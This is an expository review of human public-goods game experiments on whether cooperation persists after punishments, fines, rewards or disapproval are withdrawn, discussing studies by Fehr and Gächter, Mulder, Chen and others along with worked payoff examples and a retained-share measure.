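# Does cooperation last after sanctions are withdrawn? Evidence from human experiments

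## How a sanction-removal experiment works

In a sanction-removal experiment, people play a cooperation game under some form of enforcement, then keep playing after the experimenter removes it. The enforcement, or sanction, can be a punishment, a fine, a reward or an expressed judgement, as long as it depends on how much a player contributes to the group. Economists and social psychologists run these experiments to find out whether the extra cooperation lasts. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) point out in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a statistical synthesis of laboratory studies, that strong incentives with complete monitoring are often unfeasible or undesirable. It therefore matters how people behave where there is no enforcement.

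### The public-goods game

Sanction-removal experiments usually use the public-goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens, and all members simultaneously decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including any who put nothing in. Researchers measure cooperation by the amount each player puts in, called the contribution. A free rider contributes little or nothing and still collects a share of what the others gave.

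Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that many later researchers copied. Four players receive 20 tokens each per round. A player *i* who contributes $g_i$ tokens earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + a\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4), \qquad a = 0.4$$

The first part, $20 - g_i$, is what the player kept. The number *a* is the marginal per capita return: what one contributed token pays back to each group member, the contributor included. (Multiplying the pool by 1.6 and splitting it four ways comes to the same thing.)

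If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps the original 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pool holds 60, the three contributors earn 24 each, and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44, more than the 32 each player earns when everyone contributes.

A contributed token therefore costs its owner 0.6 tokens, whatever the others do, and gives the other three players 1.2 tokens in total. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever *a* is below 1 and *a* times the number of players is above 1. People who care only about their own money, and who know that everyone else does too, should contribute nothing. The same is true in a repeated game if they know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason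 to build goodwill in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

### Why contributions fall when nobody enforces them

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants and found that players contributed an average of 49 percent of their endowment in the first round. Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, a pace that takes a group to about 27 percent by round ten. In an earlier survey of 12 experiments, cited by Fehr and Gächter, 73 percent of 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. According to Wittek, van Bavel and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding sustainable cooperation*, cooperation declines faster in games where players have to hold back from draining a shared stock that already exists.

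When an experimenter withdraws a sanction in round 20, contributions would probably have been falling anyway. This is much of the reason these experiments are hard to interpret.

The most common explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute more when others are expected to do the same. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured it directly in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other three group members might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers could determine real payments. By this test, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders who entered zero throughout. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the rest fitted no pattern.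 The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, stating in each how much they expected the others to contribute.

Each player's new expectation was roughly a weighted average of their previous one (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42). This updating would not have lowered contributions by itself. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched others exactly, contributions stayed flat. Actual contributions fell because most people match others only in part. Averaged over all players, the tables amount to giving about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others give. If a group of such players starts at 8 tokens, close to the actual opening average, and expects in each round what it saw in the last, they give 4.4 tokens in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, even though none of them is a pure free rider. Actual contributions fell more gradually,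 by about 0.64 tokens a round, because people revised their expectations slowly and gave somewhat more than their tables implied.

Burton-Chellew and West dispute this explanation. They argue that many players begin confused about the payoffs and learn from their own earnings that giving costs them money. If so, contributions should fall faster when a player's own choice accounts for more of the variation in that player's earnings. They measure this influence as $(1-a)/[(1-a)+a(n-1)]$, where *n* is the group size, which comes to one third in the four-player game above. Across the 237 games, contributions did fall faster where influence was greater. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) then varied what 616 participants in Lausanne could see. Contributions fell by 3.6 points a round in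 groups whose members saw only their own earnings, compared with 1.9 in groups whose members saw only what others gave. The conditional-cooperation account has even more difficulty explaining why 82 percent of participants contributed something when their three partners were computers.

Researchers still disagree about how far confusion explains cooperation in public goods games. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and found that they contributed more when playing with humans than with computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of the trained participants in one of the two experiments still got a comprehension question wrong. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of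 conditional cooperation*, argue that changing beliefs about others cannot by themselves explain the decline in contributions, a position that doesn't fit neatly with either side.

Both processes are probably at work. The Zurich students' tables agreed with how they played in the ordinary rounds, though only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.4). In Lausanne, displaying earnings sped up the decline, even though a player who fully understands the rules and can see what others gave learns nothing new from the display. The difference matters once sanctions are introduced, because someone who has spent ten rounds under threat of punishment may not have discovered how much free riding earns without it. High contributions just after the threat ends could therefore reflect unfinished learning rather than a new habit or norm.

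Cooperation also fades outside the laboratory, where confusion is a less likely cause. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrower groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Members were jointly responsible for a loan, and if the group failed to repay in full, all of them lost access to credit. Within a loan, the share of each instalment that groups paid on time fell by about 2.2 percentage points a month, but it rebounded whenever a new loan began. Borrowers said they got tired of paying. Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading effort and motivation, and argue that neither learning nor strategic calculation caused it.

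### The kinds of sanction

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what the others contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Fehr and Gächter's version, a player could assign up to ten points to each group member, and each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9 and ten cost 30. If each of the other three players assigns one point to the lone free rider, at a total cost of 3 tokens, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8. That makes free riding slightly less profitable than contributing fully, which would have earned the player 32.

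A purely selfish player would not spend even one token to punish someone, and would expect nobody else to. People punish anyway, and in Fehr and Gächter's sessions contributions rose steeply when players could punish each other and dropped as soon as they no longer could.

The size of peer punishment's effect depends heavily on the setting. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, with groups of 2 to 20 players, games of 1 to 30 rounds and marginal per capita returns from 0.06 to 0.7. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment, but both the punisher and the punished lose money when it is used. Its effect on group earnings, measured on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation, ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent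 loss.

A centralized sanction comes from a fixed rule or an authority such as a government, a manager or the experimenter. In the four-player game, a token kept is worth 0.6 more to its owner than a token contributed, so an automatic fine of 0.7 for each token kept makes full contribution the selfish choice. Once the fine is removed, the selfish choice is again to contribute nothing. Rewards change the same calculation by paying people to contribute. Peers can hand out rewards or punishments, and so can third parties who have no stake in the pool. In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave third parties the power to punish, to reward or to do both, and cooperation rose strongly when they could do both.

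Balliet and colleagues combined 187 measured effects of punishments and rewards on cooperation. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no detectable difference between sanctions from peers and sanctions from a central source. These figures measure cooperation while sanctions are in force, so we can't use them to judge whether it lasts after sanctions are withdrawn.

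Expressed disapproval is a sanction that involves no money. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, let members of some groups send each other numerical disapproval points over 40 rounds, while members of other groups could pay to punish each other. For the first seven rounds, the two sanctions worked about equally well. After that, contributions under disapproval declined, and in the last seven rounds they were no higher than in groups without any sanction. Because a sanction can lose its effect while it is still in place, withdrawing it in round 7 is a different test from withdrawing it in round 40.

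Monitoring means observing what people contribute, with or without consequences. It tends to travel with sanctions, since nobody can punish a free rider they cannot identify, and this creates a trap for the experimenter. In Fehr and Gächter's punishment rounds players saw each member's contribution; in the rounds without punishment they saw only the group total. Taking away the punishment therefore took away information as well. (They checked. In two extra sessions without punishment, players saw every contribution and gave about the same as those who did not.)

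Who plays with whom also affects behavior after the sanction is removed. In a fixed group, the same people stay together throughout. In a reshuffled group, the computer draws new partners every round, and with 24 people in a session, the chance of meeting the same three again in the next round is below 0.1 percent. Balliet and colleagues found punishment more effective in fixed groups. When the sanction ends, members of a fixed group still remember how their partners behaved, while members of a reshuffled group have only their own habits and a general idea of what people in the room are like.

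### Taking the sanction away

In the simplest removal design, groups play some rounds with the sanction, followed by a removal phase without it. Fehr and Gächter ran ten rounds of each phase, and reversed the order in other sessions to see whether it mattered. They told players about the second phase only after the first had ended, so nobody could prepare for the change.

A fuller design has unsanctioned rounds at the start as well as the end. In *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), fixed groups of four played 30 rounds, with the sanction available only in rounds 11 to 20. Some groups could punish, which cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Others could send a message stating how much one should contribute and why, and a third set could do both. Players saw every member's contribution in all 30 rounds, which avoids the information problem. Average contributions,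 out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Available in rounds 11–20 | Before (rounds 1–10) | Under the sanction (rounds 16–20) | After (rounds 21–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment and message | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

In the first row, contributions fell by almost two thirds once punishment ended and settled 40 percent below where the same groups had begun. Contributions were already falling in rounds 1 to 10, before anyone could punish, so a group that never faced sanctions might well have reached 3.75 tokens, or less, by rounds 21 to 30. The experiment had no such group, so its results cannot show whether punishment did harm.

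In the removal phase, groups that had combined punishment with messages gave 5.3 tokens more than groups that had only punished, although both now played under identical rules. They had already given about 2 tokens more before the sanctions began, possibly by chance, so the sanction phase may have produced the remaining 3 or so. This is evidence that what happened under the sanctions still affected giving after they were removed, but we can't tell from it how much of either sanction's effect lasted.

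### Three comparisons and the retained share

A researcher can compare cooperation in the removal phase with its level under the sanction, the group's own level before the sanction, or the level in a never-sanctioned control group, which plays the same number of rounds without any sanction. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Here is an invented data set, again in tokens out of 20.

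| | Rounds 1–10 (no sanction) | Rounds 11–20 (sanction for the first group only) | Rounds 21–30 (no sanction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned group | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Never-sanctioned control | 10 | 8 | 3 |

After the sanction is removed, people give 8 tokens. The control group shows that they would have been giving 3 by this point without a sanction, so cooperation is 5 tokens higher than it would otherwise have been. Comparing the 8 tokens only with the group's own earlier giving would hide this effect. The group gave 18 tokens under the sanction, so cooperation would seem to have collapsed, and 10 before the sanction was introduced, so the sanction would seem to have done harm.

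The retained share puts the third comparison into a single number. It is the gap between the sanctioned group and the control in the removal phase, divided by the gap while the sanction was in force:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{during}} - C_{\text{during}}} = \frac{8 - 3}{18 - 8} = 0.5$$

where *S* is the sanctioned group's average contribution and *C* the control's. Half the effect of the sanction is still there. A retained share of 1 would mean that all of it survived and 0 that none did. A negative value would mean that the formerly sanctioned group had fallen below people who never faced a sanction at all, which is what real damage would look like.

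The retained share, *R*, is imprecise when its denominator, the sanction's effect while in force, is small. Alsobay and colleagues found that peer punishment raised contributions by an average of 7 percentage points. With an effect of that size, an error of one percentage point in the removal phase shifts *R* by 14 percentage points. *R* is meaningless if the sanction had stopped working before it was removed, as disapproval had in the late rounds that Sparks and colleagues observed. Harm from a sanction is also hard to detect once contributions in the control group have decayed. In the invented example, a harmed group could fall at most 3 tokens below the control, so *R* could not drop below −0.3 however badly the sanction had backfired.

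Researchers also need to run the control group, even though assuming its results would save money. In the 40-round experiment, cooperation in the groups without any sanction declined as expected, recovered around round 20 to roughly its opening level, then declined again. Sparks and colleagues had not predicted the recovery and could only guess at its cause. A researcher who assumed that the early decline would continue would have credited a sanction with an effect it did not have.

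### Three competing answers

One view is that cooperation falls back to where it would have been without the sanction, because the sanction changed only the payoff from free riding. The retained share should then be about zero. A second view is that cooperation falls even lower, because enforcement damages people's trust in one another or, as Wittek and colleagues maintain, their own motivation to cooperate. The retained share should then be negative. A third view is that part of the gain remains because a habit or norm has formed, so the retained share should be positive. The 2019 study *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* reports persistence consistent with this view.

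## The view that cooperation lasts only while sanctions do

On the view that a sanction changes only the payoff from free riding, the motives that make contributions decline in ordinary public-goods games also explain what happens after a fine is removed, without any special psychology of punishment.

### When a penalty is large enough to deter

In the four-player game, contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 tokens. Suppose the player owes a fine *F* on every token withheld, and has to pay it with probability *p*. Someone who cares only about money, and has no particular fear of risk, contributes if

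$$pF > 1 - a = 0.6$$

Under this condition, a small drop in the expected fine can stop a player from giving anything. An automatic fine of 0.7 meets the condition, but if the authority catches only four in five withheld tokens, the expected fine drops to 0.56 and the same player gives nothing. Once the fine ends, the left-hand side is zero. The condition doesn't depend on past fines, so it makes no difference whether the fine was in force for ten rounds or a thousand.

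Peer punishment also passes this test on average, although nobody sets the rate. Fehr and Gächter estimated that for each token players gave less than the others, they received about 0.42 punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 in reshuffled ones. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings. At typical contribution levels, withholding one more token therefore cost a player about 1.3 tokens in a fixed group and 0.67 in a reshuffled group. Both figures are above 0.6, the second only slightly. They are rough, since they average over players and rounds, but they fit what people did. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of players in fixed groups contributed all their tokens. In reshuffled groups, contributions were scattered across the whole range, and only 14 percent were at the most common level, 15 tokens.

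If this is how punishment works, harsher punishment should produce more cooperation. *Path dependence in public-good games* (Bruttel and Friehe, 2011) reports that an earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and Normann found this effect. Contributions held steady when each token spent on punishment removed two from the target, but rose when it removed four, averaging 17.9 of 20 tokens in rounds 6 to 10.

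The expectation of punishment deters people, whether or not they ever receive it. Fudenberg and Pathak, in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, found that fear of punishment can raise contributions as effectively as punishment itself. Announcing that punishment is over should therefore reduce cooperation immediately. A sanction that ended without an announcement would continue to deter people until they noticed it was gone.

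### How a few free riders pull the others down

If everyone were selfish, contributions would drop to zero in the first round after sanctions are removed. They don't, and defenders of this view have to explain why. Fehr and Gächter assume that groups contain both selfish people and conditional cooperators, and that some people are also willing to pay to punish free riders.

While punishment is available, players willing to use it can make selfish players contribute, which gives conditional cooperators good reason to contribute too. Without it, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by no longer contributing, which hurts the other cooperators as much as the free rider. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which a minority of selfish players can stop a fair-minded majority from cooperating when there is no punishment, while even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce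 full cooperation when there is.

Cooperation can fall quickly once sanctions end, even if only one member of a group is selfish. In a hypothetical group of four, everyone gives 18 tokens under threat of punishment. One member is selfish, and the other three each match the average that they saw the others give in the previous round. When the threat ends, the selfish member gives nothing. The other three still give 18, but each now sees the others give an average of 12 (18, 18 and 0). Over the next four rounds they give 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6. The group average falls from 18 under the threat to 13.5, 9, 6, 4 and 2.7 in the five rounds without it.

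Each member of this group, whether cooperative or selfish, had the same motives before, during and after the punishment. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulated groups kept their contributions steady when every member exactly matched what others gave, but adding one person who gives nothing is enough to make the whole group's contributions fall. The fall is steeper when people match others only in part, as most people do.

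### Switching punishment off and on

The main evidence for this view comes from Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which every participant played ten rounds with peer punishment and ten without. They recruited 112 students from many fields other than economics for five sessions in early 1996. Three sessions used reshuffled groups, and two of these began with punishment and one without. The other two sessions used fixed groups, four of which began with punishment and six without.

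After the first ten rounds, participants in the sessions that started with punishment received a sheet that began "We will now repeat this experiment with one change". The change was that there was no longer a second stage in which they could punish one another, and the sheet included no reason for this.

In the two reshuffled sessions that began with punishment, contributions held steady at around 12 of 20 tokens while punishment was available. When it ended after round 10, contributions dropped significantly in the next round (p = 0.0012) and kept falling until round 18, then settled slightly below 2 tokens. In the session with the opposite order, contributions sank to about 2 tokens without punishment, jumped when it was introduced and reached 13 by the end.

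Contributions changed in the first round after the rules did, falling when punishment was removed and rising when it was introduced. Someone who learned only from past earnings would have needed a few rounds to discover that free riding had become safe or dangerous, so many people must have worked out in advance what the new rules meant. Fehr and Gächter make this point against models in which selfish players learn purely from experience. The immediate change also counts against a strong version of the idea that ten rounds of enforcement leave people cooperating out of habit.

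Free riders responded most to punishment. Fehr and Gächter defined them as people who gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment available. Free riders made up 53 percent of participants in the reshuffled sessions and 20 percent in the fixed groups. When punishment was available, they gave 10 to 12 tokens more on average.

People who stay in the same group, or might meet again, may have reasons to cooperate that have little to do with the immediate penalty. Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which no participant met any other twice within a phase, with six rounds of punishment followed by six without. The gap in cooperation between the phases was again large, and players couldn't have been protecting a relationship with future partners.

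Their evidence on how individuals respond to being punished is weaker. In fixed groups, players who were punished after giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89 percent of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Deterrence could explain this, but the 2019 review *Punishment* sets out another explanation. Free riders in a cooperative group see others giving more than they do, and any who are conditional cooperators would raise their contributions even without a penalty. The jumps when punishment starts and stops are harder to explain this way, since they happen before anyone has seen what others do under the new rules.

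Later experiments found the same drop. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, ran 12 fixed groups in Indiana and Lyon through ten rounds without punishment, ten with it and ten more without. Average contributions rose from 6.0 to 11.1 tokens, then fell to 4.8. Ten of the 12 groups gave less at the end than at the beginning. Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, compared a fine with a recommendation and a non-monetary reward. The fine produced the highest contributions, but they dropped suddenly when it ended.

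Masclet and colleagues also let players in 11 other groups assign disapproval points that cost nobody anything. Contributions still rose, from 6.6 tokens to 9.0, before falling to about 3.5 when the points were no longer available. Money may still have mattered, because disapproval in a fixed group can act as a warning that the sender will soon stop contributing, which would reduce the recipient's future earnings. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who received more points also tended to raise their contributions more in reshuffled groups, where such a warning carries no threat. The deterrence condition can explain this if *F* includes the discomfort of other people's disapproval as well as lost money. Disapproval then works by making free riding less attractive, and its effect should end when nobody can express it any more.

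### Comparing the two orders

A drop in cooperation after a sanction is removed doesn't show that the sanction had no lasting effect. Some of Fehr and Gächter's participants played the rounds without punishment first, which allows a partial comparison with people who had not yet faced punishment. The average contributions below, in tokens out of 20, come from regrouping the figures in their tables by order of play. Fehr and Gächter did not report the averages in this form.

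| Contributions in rounds without punishment | Played first, before any punishment | Played second, after ten rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.6 | 7.35 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reshuffled sessions, all ten rounds | 4.5 | 3.35 |
| Reshuffled sessions, last round | 2.0 | 1.8 |

When fixed groups played without punishment, people gave almost exactly the same amount whether or not they had already spent ten rounds with it. This suggests that punishment left neither a lasting norm of cooperation nor lasting damage to it. Punishment did have a large effect while it was available. In the first ten rounds, groups that could punish gave 16.1 tokens on average, 8.5 more than groups that couldn't.

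The reshuffled sessions suggest harm slightly more strongly, with an average of 3.35 tokens after punishment compared with 4.5 before it. But the 3.35 is an average of two sessions, at 2.7 and 4.0, and the 4.5 comes from a single session. The two sessions after punishment had identical rules yet differed by 1.3 tokens, while the higher of them was only 0.5 below the session before punishment. By the last round, there was hardly any difference between the two orders.

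The match between 7.35 and 7.6 is weak evidence that punishment had no lasting effect. The 7.35 comes from four groups and the 7.6 from six, and individual groups ranged from 3.9 to 10.6 tokens. With that much variation, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.7 tokens lower after punishment to 3.2 tokens higher. These data could therefore have missed a lasting benefit of more than a third of the original 8.5-token effect, or harm of about the same size.

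The comparison also mixes the effect of past punishment with the effect of experience. Groups that had already faced punishment were playing rounds 11 to 20, while the others were new to the game and playing rounds 1 to 10. If control groups that had never faced punishment had given only 5 tokens in rounds 11 to 20, the 7.35 tokens given by the previously punished groups would be evidence that part of the benefit had lasted.

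However, stopping a game and announcing a new one tends to raise contributions for a while, whatever came before. Economists call this a restart effect. A control group with the same interruption might have returned to 7.6 or higher. Fehr and Gächter's experiment can't show whether this would have happened, because every group that began without punishment faced it in the second half.

The results are therefore consistent with sanctions having no lasting effect, but also with a modest lasting benefit or harm. They do rule out the claim that ten rounds of peer punishment made full cooperation self-sustaining, because contributions fell from 16 tokens to an average of 7.

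### Contributions that outlast the incentive

This view is hardest to reconcile with experiments in which people keep giving more than a control group for several rounds after an incentive ends. If behaviour depended only on current payoffs, the gap should close immediately.

In a properly controlled experiment, Bruttel and Friehe put 164 students in Konstanz into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with peer punishment available throughout. For some groups, the experimenters doubled the pool in the first ten rounds, so that contributing a token cost its owner 0.5. They then multiplied the pool by only 1.2, which raised the cost to 0.7. Control groups played with the lower multiplier from the start. In rounds 11 and 12, groups that had started with the higher multiplier still gave more than the control groups (p = 0.02 and 0.05). From round 13 on, there was no detectable difference.

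This experiment tests temporary incentives in general, because the incentive that ended was a higher return rather than a sanction, and punishment remained in place. Still, it shows that an incentive's effect can last a couple of rounds after the incentive ends and then disappear.

Defenders of the view can explain such a delay by people's expectations. People who have just seen their group cooperate expect it to continue, and conditional cooperators act on what they expect. In the earlier example, the three cooperators revised their expectations completely after each round. If they revised them as slowly as the students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment did, their contributions would fall by about 15 percent a round, from 18 tokens to 8 after five rounds. A never-sanctioned group with the same mix of people, starting at 10 tokens in round 1, would give about 2 by round 11. The formerly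 sanctioned group would stay ahead for many rounds, even though the sanction had changed nobody's values or habits.

Bruttel and Friehe's data offer some support for this. Before rounds 1 and 11, they asked participants how much they expected others to give over the next ten rounds. Those with the higher return gave more in rounds 1 to 10 than participants had predicted, and Bruttel and Friehe suggest that this surprise helped to keep contributions up for a while afterwards. In other groups, punishment was cheap for the first ten rounds and then doubled in price. These participants expected more cooperation in the second half than they got, and contributions fell quickly.

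Expectations can explain a slow return to the control group's level more easily than a fall below it. Bruttel and Friehe (2014), in *Can short-term incentives induce long-lasting cooperation?*, the published version of the study, report that contributions in both sets of groups eventually trended below the control. The differences in individual late rounds were too small to distinguish from chance, so this is at most a hint that the incentives damaged cooperation. It would be a more serious problem for the view if contributions stayed above the control and the gap stopped shrinking long after people had seen how their partners behaved without the incentive, because slow learning about other people couldn't explain the remaining difference.

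## The view that sanctions make people trust each other less

Several social psychologists argue that a sanction leaves people trusting one another less than if they had never had it. If so, contributions after the sanction is removed can fall below those of a control group that never had one. By contrast, optimism left over from the sanction would keep contributions up for a while.

### How a fine could undermine trust

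In *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) base the argument on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain each other's behaviour. When an action has an obvious outside cause, observers give less weight to the person's own motives. For example, an employee who works late while the boss is in the room gets less credit for dedication than one who works late alone.

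In a public-goods game with a fine, players attribute others' contributions to the fine, so they learn little about what the same people would do without it. When the fine is removed, they lose their reason to expect contributions. Conditional cooperators then hold back before they have seen anyone else contribute less. Each of them sees the others giving little and takes this as proof that their suspicion was right. In principle, cooperation could collapse in a group whose members were all willing to contribute.

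A small calculation shows how the fine hides people's motives. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a partner is a willing cooperator, who contributes 90 percent of the time whether or not there is a fine. Otherwise the partner is an opportunist, who contributes 90 percent of the time under a fine but only 20 percent of the time without one. If the partner contributes when there is no fine, the chance that this is a willing cooperator rises to

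$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

If the partner contributes under a fine, the 0.2 becomes 0.9 and the answer is 0.5, exactly where the player began.

In this example the fine stops trust from growing but doesn't reduce it. For trust to fall, people must also see the fine as a bad sign about their group. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that people under surveillance infer that members of their group can't be trusted. Players may likewise infer from a fine that their group couldn't manage without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that trust may also fall because seeing somebody free ride despite a fine is especially discouraging.

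The argument applies to rewards as well as punishment, because a bonus for contributing is also an outside reason to contribute and so should raise the same doubts. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which contracts similarly hindered the growth of trust between the people bound by them.

### Evidence that trust falls

Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found signs of this pessimism with a fine that made no difference to anybody's payoff. They gave 124 students in Leiden 10 chips each and told them they were playing with three other people. If the four contributed at least 30 chips in total, they would share a bonus of 60 guilders. For some participants, each chip they kept was worth 1 guilder. For the rest, it was worth 1.25 guilders but they were fined 0.25, so they also ended up with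 1 guilder.

After a single decision, Mulder and colleagues told a third of the participants that their group had reached the target, a third that it had failed, and the rest nothing. They then asked everyone to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely a group would be to earn the bonus in a similar game without a fine. Participants who had played with a fine rated the chances at 3.61, compared with 4.28 among those who had never had one. Those who had played with a fine were also more in favour of having one in the next game (4.55 against 3.69). Mulder and colleagues conclude that a sanctioning system creates the need for itself.

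The attribution argument explains only part of this result. Participants who had experienced the fine were also more pessimistic about future games *with* a fine, rating the chances at 4.34 compared with 5.39 among those who had not, a larger gap than for games without a fine. Someone who thinks others cooperate because of a fine should expect them to keep cooperating while the fine is in place. The experience seems to have lowered participants' opinion of the group in general, or perhaps of fines, since the one they had just seen was small and changed nothing.

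*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known evidence. It introduced the removal design to social psychology as the "Removing The Sanction" paradigm. Participants played one round with a sanction on free riding and one without it, while a control group never had the sanction. Over three experiments, participants who had experienced the sanction trusted the other members of their group less. Trust here meant believing that others are *internally* motivated to cooperate, which is narrower than expecting them to contribute for any reason.

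According to Chen and colleagues, participants in this study received no feedback about what others had contributed. They therefore could not have seen others cooperate and attributed it to the fine. Either they imagined others contributing out of fear, or the existence of the fine was enough to make them suspicious.

Chen and colleagues did provide feedback. In the second of their two experiments, 128 students at an American university worked in groups of four for an imaginary company, translating web pages into Hungarian. Each day they divided ten hours between their own projects and a group project, which paid double but split the pay equally among the four. The first five-day week had no sanction. In the second week, some groups faced a fine of 25 hours for whoever had contributed least on a randomly chosen day, and others could earn a bonus of 25 hours for contributing most. A third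 set received an email from their supervisor asking them to cooperate, and control groups received nothing. All groups then played a third week without fines or bonuses.

At the end of the second week, participants saw what each member had contributed and rated statements such as whether they could trust the others to put in their share of hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.98 in groups with a fine or bonus, 3.34 in control groups and 3.72 in groups that had received the appeal. As the attribution argument predicts, people in the sanctioned groups did not trust their partners more than people in the control groups did, even though they had just seen their partners contribute about a third more.

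It is less certain that sanctions reduced trust in this experiment. Chen and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.01), but they compared the sanctioned groups with the control and appeal groups combined, so part of the difference is trust that the appeal created. The gap between the sanctioned and control groups alone is 0.36 points. This is about 1.5 times its standard error, as estimated from the reported test, and could easily be due to chance.

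Trust was slightly lower after fines (2.88) than after bonuses (3.09), but with eight groups of each kind the difference means little. In *The Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Intragroup Trust*, Irwin, Mulder and Simpson (2014) compared punishments and rewards directly, again with one round under the sanction and one without. They concluded overall that sanctions harm trust within groups.

The claim that sanctions reduce trust therefore has good support. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023), who did not themselves find that sanctions harmed cooperation, describe the findings on trust as consistent. But the evidence comes from questionnaires, mostly given after experimenters imposed fines or bonuses, and Mulder worked on all of the experiments except those by Chen and colleagues. It is less informative about peer punishment, where a player who spends money to punish a free rider also gives the others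 a reason to think well of the punisher.

### Whether cooperation falls as well

In the 2006 experiments, the sanction's effect on cooperation depended on how much people trusted each other to begin with. Mulder and colleagues manipulated this initial trust and found that the sanction undermined cooperation when trust had been high. Chen and colleagues summarize the same study as showing that contributions after the sanction was removed were no lower than in groups that never had one. Both descriptions can be correct if the sanction harmed cooperation only among people who started out trusting, because people who already suspected that others cooperate only out of self-interest had no trust to lose.

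In the book chapter *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006) write that the harm also depends on trust in the authority that imposes the sanction. They report that sanctions can lead people to try selfish behaviours they hadn't considered before. While punishment is available, however, it raises cooperation more in high-trust societies, according to Balliet and Van Lange in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*. High-trust groups might therefore gain the most from a sanction and also lose the most when it ends.

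The first experiment by Chen and colleagues is the strongest evidence that removing sanctions leaves people less cooperative than if they had never been sanctioned. They put 160 students in Hong Kong into groups of four and gave each student 10 points a round. They doubled the points contributed to the pool and split them equally, so a student lost 0.5 points for each point contributed. In the first five rounds, some groups fined anyone who contributed fewer than 5 points 6 points, and others gave the highest contributor a 6-point bonus. The next five rounds had no fine or bonus. Control groups played all ten rounds without either, and everyone saw each member's contribution after every round.

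Sanctioned groups contributed an average of 5.55 points under the fine or bonus and 3.86 after it was removed. Control groups contributed 5.34 in the same later rounds, significantly more than the sanctioned groups' 3.86 (p < 0.01). Chen and colleagues concluded that groups cooperate less after losing a sanction than if they had never had one.

Their analysis combines fines and bonuses into a single sanction condition, even though the two create different incentives. A selfish player facing the fine should give exactly 5 points, which lowers their earnings by 2.5 points but avoids a loss of 6. The bonus encourages players to outbid one another. The harm might have come entirely from the fine or entirely from the bonus. For example, people might have resented losing a bonus, and the combined average would not reveal this.

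A more serious problem is that the test adjusted for how much each group had contributed in the first five rounds. Researchers often adjust for differences that existed before an experiment, but the sanction was already in force during these rounds and could have changed what people gave. Suppose a sanction adds 2 points while it lasts and has no effect afterwards, and every group gives 1 point less than its natural level in the second half. A sanctioned group with a natural level of 4 gives 6 points in the first half and 3 in the second, while a control group with a natural level of 6 gives 6 and then 5. Because both groups gave 6 at first, the adjustment treats them as equally cooperative and makes the later 2-point difference look like an effect of the sanction, even though the sanctioned group was less cooperative from the start.

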